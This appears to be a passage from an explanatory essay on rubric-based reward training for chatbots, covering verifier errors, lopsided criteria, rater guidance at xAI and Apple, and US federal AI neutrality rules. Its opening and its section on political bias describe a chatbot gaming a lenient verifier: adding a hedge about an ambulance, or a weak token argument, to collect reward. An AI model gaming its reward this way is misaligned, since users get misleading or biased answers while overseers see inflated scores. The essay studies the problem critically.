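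Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. For the answer about chest pain, the reward is (4 + 2 + 0)/25 = 0.24. Autorubric's formula subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives (4 + 2 − 6)/19 = 0. The same rubric and verdicts can produce different rewards depending on the formula.

Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. The chatbot could add that an ambulance might be necessary if the pain got worse, and a careless verifier could then credit the first criterion and raise the reward to 0.64, even though the answer would still tell the user to wait.

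Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes many mistakes, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then checked the criteria that the chatbot had newly satisfied, according to the verifier, since the previous check. These are the shares that all three panel members rejected:

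| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, commonly giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other verifier.

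The rubrics had a second problem that a more accurate verifier did not solve. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

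Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer. Few required the answer to avoid something or asked the verifier to check whether a statement was true. Mahmoud and colleagues call these two types presence-based and absence-based:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
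| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

With these weights, the improvement on presence-based criteria adds about 13.4 points to the average score out of 100, and the decline on absence-based ones subtracts about 0.2. Training therefore gave the chatbot little reward for leaving out errors and padding. The criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they can't foresee every way it might mislead.

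The evidence that quality fell comes from AI judges, and no people compared the finished answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each setup only once, and they describe the lopsided weights and the decline in quality as correlated. Still, judges without the rubric preferred the original model in all four main runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Adding a criterion against padding would help only if the verifier can recognise padding. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, it identified 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

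A similar loophole could hide political bias. If a rubric gives a point for including an argument from each side, a chatbot can earn it by adding a weak argument for the side it treats worse. People on that side would probably notice, but a verifier that checks only whether an argument is present would still give the point.

### Patterns that instructions leave behind

The examples in instructions can influence people as much as the rules do. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one task about how long events last, all three examples used "How long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

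Some of this repetition would have happened anyway, since "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any samples, and the dominant patterns became much less common. This is good evidence that the samples caused part of the repetition.

The workers in these datasets were writing questions, and people who rate answers may copy examples less. But in Röttger's experiment, a short definition did not change raters' behaviour, while detailed guidelines did, and such guidelines normally include examples. If every example of a biased answer in a rubric leans left, raters may learn to spot that lean and miss the opposite one. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a large, varied set of examples. Adding more examples may not be enough, because several of the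 datasets in which workers amplified the pattern had relatively many.

### Developers' political guidance to raters

A developer can use instructions to change its raters' political judgments without replacing any of them. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its raters, whom it calls tutors. The article draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In one training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The training prompts included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

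Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* describes two further instructions from these documents. Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Each instruction is defensible, but a rater who applies both must decide which debates have two reasonable sides, and people's politics affect that decision. If the guidance names only errors associated with the left, it will push those decisions in one direction.

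This reporting shows what xAI asked of its tutors, but not how much their ratings changed Grok. Snoswell points to other influences, including Grok's pretraining text and its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made pro-Nazi remarks. Snoswell thinks instructions in the system prompt were a likely cause, including one not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

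According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the news outlet Politico reported that Apple changed its guidelines for raters after Donald Trump's election. The changes covered diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Trump himself. AppleInsider reports that they date from March 2025 and that about 200 people use the guidelines at Transperfect, a subcontractor in Barcelona. Apple and Transperfect both deny a change in policy. A new list of sensitive topics could reflect political pressure, or just what users had begun to ask about. Outsiders could judge this better if Apple published both versions of the guidelines.

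### Government rules on neutral AI

The US government has set its own standard for the chatbots it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, explains how to apply the order. Under the first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

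Raters could interpret these principles very differently. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A rater who shares that view and one who sees such policies as ordinary fairness would probably disagree about which answers are neutral. To train a chatbot on the principles, a developer would have to write more detailed rules, and its own staff would make many of the political choices.

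Federal buyers may never see those rules. OMB requires agencies to request a model's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, bias test results and training activities that affect factual accuracy. They can ask which training work was done outside the United States, which might reveal where some raters live. Neither list includes rubrics or instructions to raters. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

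Later rules differ between agencies. Harper reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued template contract language for applying both principles and called compliance mandatory. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, instead removed a ban on partisan or ideological judgments from its draft contract clause, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Like other audits of finished models, such tests could find a political lean but not its source. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026 and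 that formal rulemaking will follow.

### Whether rubrics expose bias or only move it

A fair objection to rubrics is that they move bias from the raters to the rubric's author. This can make the bias worse, because raters with opposing views partly cancel each other out, while an author's omission affects every rating in the same direction. A large group of authors can also overlook the same things. HealthBench's rubric writers came from many countries, but they were all physicians, and patients might have given more weight to tone or cost.

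Röttger and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can review and challenge it. Nobody can inspect the private standards of 40 contractors in the same way. Anyone who reads the chest-pain rubric can see that calling an ambulance is worth five times as much as plain language, and can argue for a different ratio. The public can also help write such rules, as it did for Anthropic's experimental constitution.

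But the reply holds only if developers publish their rubrics, and the public learned of xAI's guidance to its tutors from the press. Röttger and colleagues mention that 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. Employees, auditors or a court could still examine a secret rubric later, which they couldn't do with unwritten standards. But users can't contest a rubric they haven't seen, and a developer can change thousands of ratings with a single edit to it.

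Publishing a rubric's general principles is not enough, because the weights, the examples, the scoring formula and the verifier that applies them can all change which answer wins. With access to all of these, outsiders could measure the author's influence directly. They could ask several groups, such as conservatives and liberals or doctors and patients, to write their own rubrics for the same prompts, then count how often the preferred answer changes.
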